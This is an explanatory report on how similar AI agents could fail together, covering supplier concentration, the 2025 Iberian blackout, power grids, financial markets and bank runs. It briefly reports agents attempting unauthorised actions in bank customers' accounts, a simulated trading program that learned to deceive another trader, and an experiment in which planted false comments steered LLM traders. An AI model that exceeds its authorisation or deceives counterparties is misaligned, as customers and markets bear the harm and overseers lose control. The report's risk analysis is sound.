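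Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is quick only when people know which change caused the fault. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse an update that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the previous behaviour. For agents, rollback also depends on whether the provider still runs the old model. Providers regularly retire old models, and a customer that finds a fault after the old model is retired can no longer roll back to it.

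A fallback supplier helps more with outages than with shared mistakes, because models from different companies often make similar mistakes but rarely go offline together for unrelated reasons. If two providers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year, and their outages are independent, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company they both use, the figure rises to about four and a half hours. The October AWS outage affected ChatGPT, which shows that this kind of dependence exists.

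The fallback must also have spare capacity. If a provider with 40% of all agent traffic fails and every customer switches at once, the other providers have to handle two-thirds more traffic than usual. They may slow down or refuse requests, and the rerouting can spread the failure, as it did between Microsoft's servers. A firm can reduce this risk by reserving capacity and deciding which work can wait. It also has to test its agents on the second model beforehand, since instructions that work with one model may work badly with another.

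### EU and UK rules for critical suppliers

A bank can arrange its own fallback but cannot see how many other banks have chosen the same one. The European Union addresses this in the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier, and plan how to leave any supplier that supports an important function. Supervisors can use the registers to see where many firms rely on the same company.

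European supervisors can designate such a company as critical and oversee it directly. They can demand information, inspect its premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The supervisors can't fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. National authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or end their contracts with it, but that threat is hard to use when many banks could not replace the supplier quickly.

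Britain has a similar regime, also in force since January 2025. The Treasury designates critical suppliers, and the Bank of England and the financial regulators set and enforce requirements for the services those suppliers provide to finance. Suppliers have to test their resilience, report serious incidents and manage changes to their services so as to limit the risk of disruption. The requirement on changes is the most relevant to a faulty model update. But the rules bind only designated suppliers, and a year after they took effect the Treasury had designated none. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this in January 2026.

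The first EU list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank uses Claude through AWS, European regulators could therefore directly oversee the company that runs the servers but not the company that developed the model making the decisions.

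## The 2025 Iberian blackout and AI agents in power grids

AI did not cause the blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The case is still relevant because investigators have traced the cascade almost second by second, and because banks, telephone networks and data centres all depend on the power grid. A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for nearly a year. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, attributes it to a combination of weaknesses rather than a single cause.

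### How rising voltage shut down two countries

Voltage is the push that moves electricity through a wire, and too much of it can damage equipment. Spain's main lines are designed for about 400,000 volts (400 kV). *Future-Proofing GB's Power System*, by Britain's grid operator NESO, explains that operators control voltage through reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between electric and magnetic fields. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so voltage tends to rise when the grid is lightly loaded.

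Power stations can absorb reactive power, but most Spanish wind and solar plants did so only in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units at full output absorbed 10 at half output, even if the voltage was rising and the grid needed it to absorb more. Plants also have relays that disconnect them when the voltage gets high enough to threaten their equipment. A disconnected plant absorbed nothing, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants and pushed more of them to the voltage at which they would disconnect too.

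Shortly after noon, power started to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by cutting exports to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain, but this also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the voltage was still below 420 kV at 12:32. Large wind and solar plants then reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), so they absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage began to climb quickly.

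| Spanish time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
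| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, stops | |
| 12:33:29 | Total blackout | |

Spain had lost about 2,500 MW of generation by 12:33:18, including smaller losses in the minute before. This was roughly a tenth of its demand. Continental Europe keeps enough fast reserve to replace a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the grid might have survived if the disconnections had stopped there, but they sped up. All demand in both Spain and Portugal lost power, which Digital Substation, a trade site, puts at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The collapse took 32 seconds from the first large disconnection.

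Both countries had an automatic defence that worked as designed. When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls below the normal 50 cycles per second, and the defence disconnects some customers to bring demand back in line with supply. But disconnecting customers also reduces the current in the lines, and Agora Energiewende, a think tank, says this pushed the voltage even higher. The automatic separation from France was more useful because it kept the rest of Europe supplied, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

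### Faults that many power stations shared

The Spanish plants belonged to many companies and used equipment from many manufacturers, but they reacted alike because the same rule applied to all of them. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers, notes that wind and solar plants can adjust to the voltage if they are set up to do so. Spain's grid operator had noticed that the plants were not doing this and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. UKERC rejects the popular explanations that Spain had too much renewable energy or too little inertia (the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows changes in frequency). In the panel's simulations, even much more inertia would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe.

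The panel also found that several large conventional power stations often absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and that some seemed to be running on the manufacturer's default settings.

The safety margin was also small. Spain allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kV, while power stations only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some disconnected at lower voltages. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) gives the voltage on the main grid beside the Granada transformer as 417.9 kV just before the transformer disconnected, which would have been within limits even in Portugal. Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the rules. Rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could neither see nor control, also switched off.

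Spain had shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but about 42% of their capacity was disconnected at 12:32. Operators had switched some of them off minutes earlier, when the swings made the voltage dip. They had to reconnect the reactors by hand and ran out of time.

Grid cascades can also start with too much current instead of too much voltage. On 4 July 2025, an overloaded line disconnected in the Czech Republic. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), the affected area's two remaining connections then failed, and it collapsed at once because it had far too little generation. Overload spread similarly from server to server during the Microsoft 365 outage.

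### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to run the pumps, fans and controls that start them. After a total blackout, operators have to import power from a neighbouring country or use "black-start" stations, which can start without outside power. Many of these are hydroelectric.

Operators then build power islands, small areas in which one or two power stations supply a few nearby customers. They must add customers in small steps, because supply has to match demand at every moment. A town that uses 30 MW made up about 0.1% of demand on the Spanish grid before the blackout, but reconnecting it to an island that supplies 100 MW adds 30% to demand, which can slow the generators so much that they shut down again. When two islands are stable, operators synchronize and connect them.

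The table combines timings from ENTSO-E (2025), NESO and Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator.

| Spanish time | Stage of restoration |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | A first line from France carries power again |
| 13:04 | The link with Morocco reopens |
| By 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric stations begin black starts |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese stations start, after failed attempts |
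| 18:36 | A first line between Spain and Portugal reopens |
| 22:00 | Half of demand is back |
| 00:22 | Portugal's high-voltage grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's high-voltage grid is complete |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |

Restoration took about 2,000 times as long as the collapse. Islands failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, which then had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Solar plants that operators could not control upset the balance of some islands. Telephone links failed at power stations and local network companies, though the national operators' own systems kept working. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not rely on public networks, and realistic black-start tests every three years.

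Spain and Portugal were also lucky that neighbouring grids could help them recover. Britain would get less help steadying voltage and frequency, because its cables to the Continent carry direct current, though they could still supply power. By the end of 2026, NESO must be able to restore all of Britain's electricity demand within five days after a blackout.

Authorities attributed eight deaths to the blackout, including four from causes such as generator fumes and candle fires. The full toll was probably higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compares deaths with the number expected from earlier years. It estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a range of 28 to 300, mostly among women aged 85 or older. It finds no clear excess in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole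 week. The blackout may have brought forward the deaths of some very frail people by only a few days.

### What AI does in grids and factories now

Operational technology means computers that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, sorts the uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery. Near the machinery, companies mostly use predictive models trained on measurements. Companies typically use language models in business systems, sometimes on data copied from the plant.

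Forecasting is a well-established use of AI in power grids. NESO, for example, uses solar forecasts from the nonprofit Open Climate Fix, whose machine-learning model draws on satellite images. Similar models predict when equipment will need maintenance. A bad forecast can lead operators to schedule too little reserve, but people and conventional software still decide how to act on forecasts.

Other systems advise operators or do office work, and do not control physical equipment. In July 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, a language-model tool from the company OATI that analyses reports of equipment outages. In April 2025, Google and PJM, the largest American grid operator, announced a project to use AI to speed up the processing of applications to connect new power plants. Staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant search technical documents with a language-model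 tool from the company Atomic Canyon.

AI does control some equipment directly, but the known examples are narrow. CISA mentions local controllers that run small predictive models, for instance to balance loads. In 2022, a system from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. It had learned in simulation through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In 2025, Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced several such controllers at a Saudi gas plant. Yokogawa calls them AI agents, but they adjust a limited set of controls and are not language models with tools.

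Language-model agents therefore seem to have little or no direct control over power grids today, although the evidence is thin. Announcements come mainly from vendors and their customers, who have little reason to publicise failed trials. CISA's overview mixes established uses with potential ones, so it can't show how common any of them is. CISA's May announcement of newer guidance (CISA, 2026) described agents as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments", which could refer to a utility's billing system as well as its control room.

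### What similar agents could get wrong together

The easiest shared mistake to imagine involves customers' equipment, which no control room operates. Suppose 300,000 households each let an agent run a home battery that can charge or discharge at 5 kilowatts. Switching one battery from discharging to charging adds 10 kilowatts to demand. If the price falls at one o'clock and every agent switches at once, demand jumps by 3,000 MW, the most that Europe's fast reserve can cover. Spread evenly over 15 minutes, the same increase would be about 3 MW a second, which is much easier for the grid to match.

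At this scale, even a slight tendency for agents to act alike makes total demand much more variable. If each agent independently had an even chance of buying or selling, the standard deviation of total demand would be less than 3 MW. An average correlation of 0.01 between agents would raise it to 150 MW, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to about 1,060 MW.

Simple timers set to the same hour would cause the same jump, but a grid operator could learn how the timers work. Agents that read the same forecast and reason alike might choose the same minute even if their owners gave them different instructions. Power plants already cause a milder version of this problem without AI, because many of them can change their output together when market schedules change. The panel recommends smoothing such changes through connection rules or controller settings, which would also work for batteries.

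Several control rooms could also get the same bad advice. The measures that calmed the swings in April followed a protocol that the Spanish and French operators shared, and were known to raise voltage. Suppose five neighbouring operators use assistants built on one model, and it recommends reconnecting lines without considering the voltage. The five steps might be unsafe together even if each is safe alone. An operator who called a neighbour for a second opinion would get the same recommendation.

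An agent with no access to grid controls could do similar damage. Suppose engineers at 50 solar plants of 40 MW each ask the same model to draft their relay settings, and it leaves out the short delay that lets a plant ride through a brief rise in voltage. The plants run normally for months. When the voltage next spikes, all 50 disconnect and the grid loses 2,000 MW, as much as in the three large disconnections in Spain. Restricting agents to business systems would not prevent this, because the engineers would enter the faulty settings themselves. Testing each plant's settings against the grid rules would prevent it, and the panel recommends such checks for the settings people choose now.

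### Protections that do not depend on AI

Relays are the fastest protection. They act on their own measurements, so a false message from an agent can't delay them, though an agent with permission to change their settings could. In Spain they also drove the cascade, because each one protected its own plant even though disconnecting it harmed the grid. But the equipment disconnected before the high voltage could wreck it, so operators could restart the power stations within hours.

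Physical limits also cap the damage from one device, but not from 300,000 devices acting together. A 5-kilowatt battery can't draw 50 kilowatts, whatever an agent tells it to do, and a heavy turbine can change speed only gradually.

People can also run much of the grid by hand, which is slow but makes a restart possible. They could not have stopped the cascade in April, because only 22 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of synchronism. A language-model agent that needs ten seconds per step would have had time for only two, so such agents are more likely to matter in the hours before a collapse, when operators plan reserves and settings, and in the hours after it. An agent in a distant data centre might be unreachable during a restart if communications fail, so control rooms need staff who can do the work without it.

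### Government guidance on AI in infrastructure

CISA and its partners warn about this loss of skill in their December 2025 guidance, which says that operators who rely on AI may forget how to run equipment manually and may miss a danger that the AI misses. The agencies also note that AI can distract operators with false alarms and can become less accurate as a plant changes. If nobody can explain why a model made a decision, it takes longer to find the fault and recover.

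The agencies ask infrastructure owners to follow four principles: understand the risks of AI, check that each use in industrial control is worth the risks, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. Owners should also include AI in their incident response plans. The guidance covers agents, but most of it applies to any machine-learning system.

On 1 May 2026, agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, issued guidance specifically on AI agents. The 30-page document is the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance on the subject, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the agencies advise organisations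 never to give agents broad access to critical systems and to use them only for low-risk tasks. The agencies also tell organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency, as quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*.

A utility that followed this advice would keep language-model agents away from its switches for now. But the advice is not binding, and it leaves the utility to judge which tasks are low-risk. Its staff might mistake drafting relay settings for paperwork. The utility also cannot apply the guidance to its customers' batteries, which together could move more power than many of its own plants.

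### Gartner's forecast for 2028

The consultancy Gartner (2026) expects a misconfigured AI system to shut down critical national infrastructure in at least one G20 country by 2028. The forecast covers AI in "cyber physical systems", Gartner's term for computer systems that interact with the physical world, including industrial controls, robots and drones, so it is not specifically about language-model agents. Gartner analyst Wam Voster, quoted by IT-Online, expects the cause to be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". Gartner recommends an override that lets people take back control.

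The main criticism of the forecast is that Gartner has not published a full method for it. Without one, outsiders can't tell what evidence it rests on, how probable Gartner considers the event or how large a shutdown would count. Past blackouts give only a rough guide. UKERC cites an average of one or two major power outages a year worldwide, so two to six might occur by the forecast's 2028 deadline, depending on how one reads it. A blackout would fulfil the forecast only if it hit a G20 country and misconfigured AI caused it. The Iberian blackout would not have qualified even if AI had caused it, because neither Spain nor Portugal is itself a G20 member.

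The kind of accident Voster describes is plausible, and CrowdStrike's faulty file caused one without any AI. The override is therefore sensible even if the date proves wrong, as long as staff can reach it when networks are down and still know how to run the plant.

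## AI agents in financial markets and bank deposits

Financial firms affect one another through prices and withdrawals, which can change within seconds. Automated trading caused a market collapse well before language models existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down for the day, fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) puts the temporary loss of market value at nearly $1 trillion.

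### The flash crash of 2010

According to the SEC and the CFTC, the two American market regulators, the crash began when a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-speed trading programs bought the first contracts and then began trading them among themselves. This raised the number of trades without bringing in new buyers, and the fund's program sold faster in response. If 10,000 contracts changed hands once in a minute, it would sell 900 in the next minute, or 1,800 if the same contracts changed hands twice. The whole sale took about 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using methods that took account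 of price and time.

Then many firms' systems automatically stopped trading because prices had moved so far, and standing offers to buy the contracts fell to $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 p.m., a safety mechanism at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers had returned and the price soon began to rise.

The pause applied only to the futures. Some individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and a few traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. CME, which runs the futures exchange, disputed that the fund's sale had caused the crash, because the sale made up less than 9% of trading while it was under way. Nobody has found that a broken program caused the crash, and the fund's program and the high-speed traders' systems mostly did what their owners had set them to do.

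### What agents do in finance now

In *Agents of change*, a speech at a central banking conference, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. In payments, consumers and merchants have mainly used agents for recommendations, and people still carry out the transactions. Technology and payment companies are working to automate this step.

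Private investors may be adopting AI faster than professionals. The American broker Robinhood reported about 150,000 agentic trading accounts in September 2026, a figure inferred from the statement in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) that 1,500 agents would be about 1% of them. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, cites a survey of 938 American investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. Neither source shows how much money agents can move without approval.

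### Copying the crowd and thinking alike

Investors herd when they ignore their own information and copy others. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested whether AI models do this by repeating an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In each round, eight traders take turns to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. The price adjusts after each trade.

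In the first version of the game, following the hint is always best, because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed. Four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, fully followed their hints in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the second version, the price adjusts too slowly, so copying the crowd is sometimes profitable. The models still followed their hints 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. They never copied the crowd, although doing so would have been profitable in more than a third of decisions.

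Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve warned in February 2025 that agents directed to maximise profit might converge on the same strategies and fuel bubbles and crashes, InvestmentNews reported. Hansen and Lee's results only partly support this. Telling the models to act as professional traders who maximise their firm's profit made little difference, but they herded when the prompt specified the situations in which copying the crowd was profitable. With that prompt, they copied the crowd in 47% of decisions in the second version of the game, and their average winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. No real investor could write such a prompt, because nobody knows in advance when the crowd is right. But firms that train agents to earn more may also teach them to herd.

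The models ignored the crowd, but their reasons are less reassuring. Many valued the asset from their own hint alone, at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one. In one round, after a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, two agents chose, without copying each other, to buy even if their hint was bad. One explained that 30 was still more than the price. This would have been a bad trade, because a bad hint combined with the information in the price made the asset worth only about 7.

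Hansen and Lee also changed the colours that stood for good and bad hints. The results barely changed when green meant good and red meant bad. When the colours were reversed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade in every decision, even though the instructions explained the colours, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet had managed a quarter of the money in this market, they would all have sold on good news.

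Ross and colleagues measured this kind of similarity directly by asking seven models how much to buy or sell in 64 invented situations. They then removed the part of each answer that the gap between the share's price and its true value could explain. The remaining parts were more alike for pairs of more capable models. Pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike than other pairs. Averaging over many models reduced the variance of the remaining part only from 0.021 to about 0.010, so averaging any number of them would reduce it about as much as averaging two independent models. The evidence on capability is thin, because seven models make only 21 pairs and one unusual model affects six of them.

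They then simulated a market in one share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Agents saw a noisy estimate of that value. As agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price stayed closer to the true value. Acting alike can help the market in this way, because agents that recognise the same bargain quickly correct the price.

In a second experiment, every agent also read eight false comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When the true value rose to 120 and the price was still near 100, agents that believed the comments put the value below 100 and sold. In a market with only agents, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the error with random traders. The false comments reduced the share of trades that moved the price towards the true value from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash,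 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Each of these markets contained copies of a single model, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of shared information than about the effects of capability. The comments also instructed agents to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the result may come from agents following that instruction. Real news reports rarely all agree, and a fund with better information could profit by buying what the agents sold.

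The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own hint, which kept the agents from all making the same trades, while Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same comments. Agents that read the same news are closer to those in the study by Ross and colleagues. They might all sell at the same moment even if they ignore what other traders do.

### A simulation of agents that manage savings

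Kohli's simulation covers a whole market instead of one share. It uses the daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022 and adds agents that manage 5% of the market for private clients. Each agent forms a view of which shares will do well, adjusts the client's holdings, applies risk rules and trades immediately. The agents are simple programs, not language models. Kohli based the correlation between their views on measurements of real models, including measurements by Ross and colleagues.

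The formula for the effective number of independent decision-makers gives about 2.0 for these agents, however many clients they serve. In the model, 60% of the variation in an agent's view comes from its AI model and 40% from the client's circumstances. The correlation between the views of two clients is therefore 0.6 if they share a provider. It is 0.29 if they don't, because 48% of the variation that comes from AI models is common to all of them. At the market shares of consumer chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of use, two randomly chosen clients share a provider 66% of the time. The average correlation is then 0.49, and 1 divided by 0.49 is about 2.0. An unlimited number of small providers would raise the effective number only to 3.5.

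This concentration did not cause market-wide crashes in the simulation. An agent usually buys a share it favours with money from selling another, so agents with similar views crowd their clients into the same companies without much effect on the market as a whole. The market falls when agents sell across all their holdings at once, and in Kohli's model their risk rules make them do this. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and three in ten halve theirs after a client's portfolio has lost 15%.

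Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5% and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Annual volatility rose only from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% with the largest share, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the risk. The worst falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with an older kind of automated adviser that traded on the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates.

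The table shows how much each of several changes altered the worst falls.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% |
| Advice that depends more on the client | +6% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading after heavy trading | −35% |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The 63% cut had no measurable cost to clients. It required varied rules, slower trades and the cap, though with the first two in place the cap applied on only 0.7% of days. Among single measures, varying the settings worked best for rules that respond to volatility, and slower selling worked best for rules that respond to losses.

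Selling can also cascade, because falling prices trigger more selling. But even in a harsher version of Kohli's model, in which every agent had risk rules and prices reacted more strongly to large sales, the cascade added only about 6% to the first fall. Most of the damage in the model comes from many agents selling for the same reason on the same day.

Having more providers limits the damage when one of them fails. Kohli made the agents of a single provider wrongly pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05% if the provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. If every provider had the same fault, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how clients were divided among them. A firm that runs many agents also benefits from variety among them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates the capital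 such a firm needs to cover its recoverable losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. With 256 agents, the firm needs $153 per agent if they are independent and $782 per agent if they all share a base model, or about $39,000 and $200,000 in total.

Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The 2020 fall was 39.7% without the agents and 8.6 percentage points deeper with them. The combined measures reduced the extra fall to 2.5 points, give or take 2.6. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the end, and the market's lowest point was slightly higher than without them.

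All these results are simulated, and some follow closely from the assumptions. The simulation represents other investors only as a formula for how far prices move, so no fund buys cheap shares or tries to sell before the agents do. It has no bonds or rarely traded shares. It also limits how far an agent's view can move a client away from a long-term plan, which makes it hard for the AI models to start a panic. The finding that concentration is harmless to the wider market depends on this limit. If clients let the models choose the settings of their risk rules, one popular model could give millions of them the same threshold. Concentration would then cause the synchronised selling that Kohli treats as a separate problem.

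### Agents that sell everything at once

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gets a worse result by letting agents sell a client's whole position in a single decision. It uses decisions that real language models made in response to a headline. In one version of the market, 200 agents caused a crash in 9 of 10 runs, and 400 agents caused one in all 5 runs. It took more agents to cause a crash when sales were split into parts or when the market was deeper, with more buyers and sellers. Even with split sales, the market crashed in every run with 400 or more agents.

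A few hundred agents are a tiny fraction of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but unlike the simulated agents, those accounts don't all trade a single stock based on one model's decisions. The paper is best read as a warning about small companies' stocks that suddenly become popular. Kohli's model suits the large, busy markets where most savings are invested.

Neither kind of simulation has a real-world counterpart yet. *Agentic Trading*, a survey from May 2026, found no studies of the market impact of many agents at scale. Six months later, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found that no study it reviewed had applied the standard measures of herding to agents' live trading, or recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. It also describes a simulation in which a trading program learned to mislead another trader through a language model's social media posts,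 and raised its own profit by about 50%. If agents did the same in a real market, a regulator who saw only one firm's records might not recognise the pattern.

In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. BIS and its partners will compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules, and will look for conditions that make the models' decisions more or less alike. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no findings.

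### Trading halts and kill switches

American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. After the flash crash, regulators added a rule that stops trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a set range for 15 seconds. A halt gives people time to find out why prices are falling and gives buyers time to return.

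A trading pause works less well if sellers still want to sell when it ends. A fifteen-minute pause gives a person time to discover that a headline is false, but an agent that still has the headline in its notes may sell again as soon as trading resumes. In one test in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the agents did not start the crash, and trading paused twice in each run, but 400 agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. Safeguards that included hard limits on the agents brought the fall back to 9.2%.

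A trading halt can speed up a fall if traders rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule.

A kill switch stops a particular trader or program instead of the whole market. In 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. A switch that cut off its orders after the first minute would have prevented most of the loss. EU rules now require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, so the firm still has to sell what it bought by mistake.

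Breeden raised the possibility of a switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The flash crash shows why such a switch is hard to design. Many firms' systems stopped trading that afternoon to protect their owners, which removed buyers the market needed. If half the agents in a market run on one model and a regulator stops them all, this removes the sellers but also half the buyers. A switch that blocked only sales above a certain size would avoid some of this problem.

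Staggered selling rules act before a fall is large enough to trigger a halt, but no investment platform has much reason to adopt them alone. If one platform spreads its sales over five days while its rivals sell on the first, its clients may get the worst prices. In Kohli's simulation, staggered selling saved clients money because every agent sold slowly. Supervisors would probably have to require all platforms to stagger their sales, and Kohli argues that supervisors should treat the settings of such rules as a matter of financial stability.

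### Bank runs before and after agents

Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit, so even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits. They had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. In 2008, customers withdrew $16.7 billion over ten days from Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail.

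In 2023, people rather than AI agents moved the money. Many customers were technology companies whose investors knew one another and spread the warning quickly. Over 90% of the deposits were above the $250,000 limit of federal insurance, and the bank really had made heavy losses on its bonds. It could not transfer enough bonds to the Federal Reserve in time to borrow more cash against them. The night between the two days of withdrawals gave the authorities time to act.

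Agents could remove such delays, according to Barr (2026) in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech given in Milan on 16 November. Customers used to have to make each transfer themselves, but an agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money at once. Barr warned that this could compress a run into minutes, too fast for banks to manage cash in their usual ways or for supervisors to step in, according to *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報. Barr also said that large banks had already found agents attempting unauthorised actions in customers' accounts. This is evidence that agents are reaching accounts, but not that they are moving deposits on a large scale.

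The danger depends on how many agents act together. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and $20 billion in cash, and customers with 30% of the deposits let agents move their savings. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of moving the money on a given day, about $1.5 billion leaves that day. If every agent moves the money in response to the same headline, $30 billion leaves and the bank runs out of cash. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Barr's speech raised a similar concern about traders in financial markets who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data.

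The cause of the withdrawals also matters. A bank that loses deposits to a rival's better rate can raise its own, at some cost to its profits, but one that loses them to fear may have to sell bonds or loans at a loss, which can make even a sound bank fail. Hansen and Lee note that a run on an insolvent bank can be useful discipline, provided that depositors can tell it from a sound one. Agents that all believe the same false report, as in Ross and colleagues' experiment, can't make that distinction.

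Six weeks before Barr spoke, the trade newspaper American Banker published a more sceptical article, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026). According to the article, technical hurdles and customers' inertia make it unlikely that an agent will soon move all consumers' deposits out of their banks. The obvious hurdles are login checks, daily transfer limits and the need to open an account elsewhere. Most customers also leave their savings where they are even when another bank pays more.

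This reply is strong for the near future, but the technical hurdles will fall if banks and payment companies build systems for agents to use, as Breeden says they are doing. Inertia is harder to predict, because an agent removes the effort of switching banks but somebody has to set it up first. The argument is also about consumers, most of whose deposits are insured, whereas companies employ people to manage their cash and often keep far more than the insured amount in one bank. Silicon Valley Bank's customers overcame their inertia without agents. A few thousand companies that gave agents control of their cash could cause a fast run even if most households did nothing.

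### Consent checks and limits on withdrawals

According to 信報, Barr named three safeguards: checks that the customer has agreed to the specific action, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints on agents based on both rules and values. The first two don't depend on the agent's judgement. For example, a customer might let an agent see all balances and pay bills of up to $500 to known companies, but require a fresh confirmation on the customer's phone for any transfer to a new account. The bank would enforce these limits regardless of what the agent believed the customer wanted.

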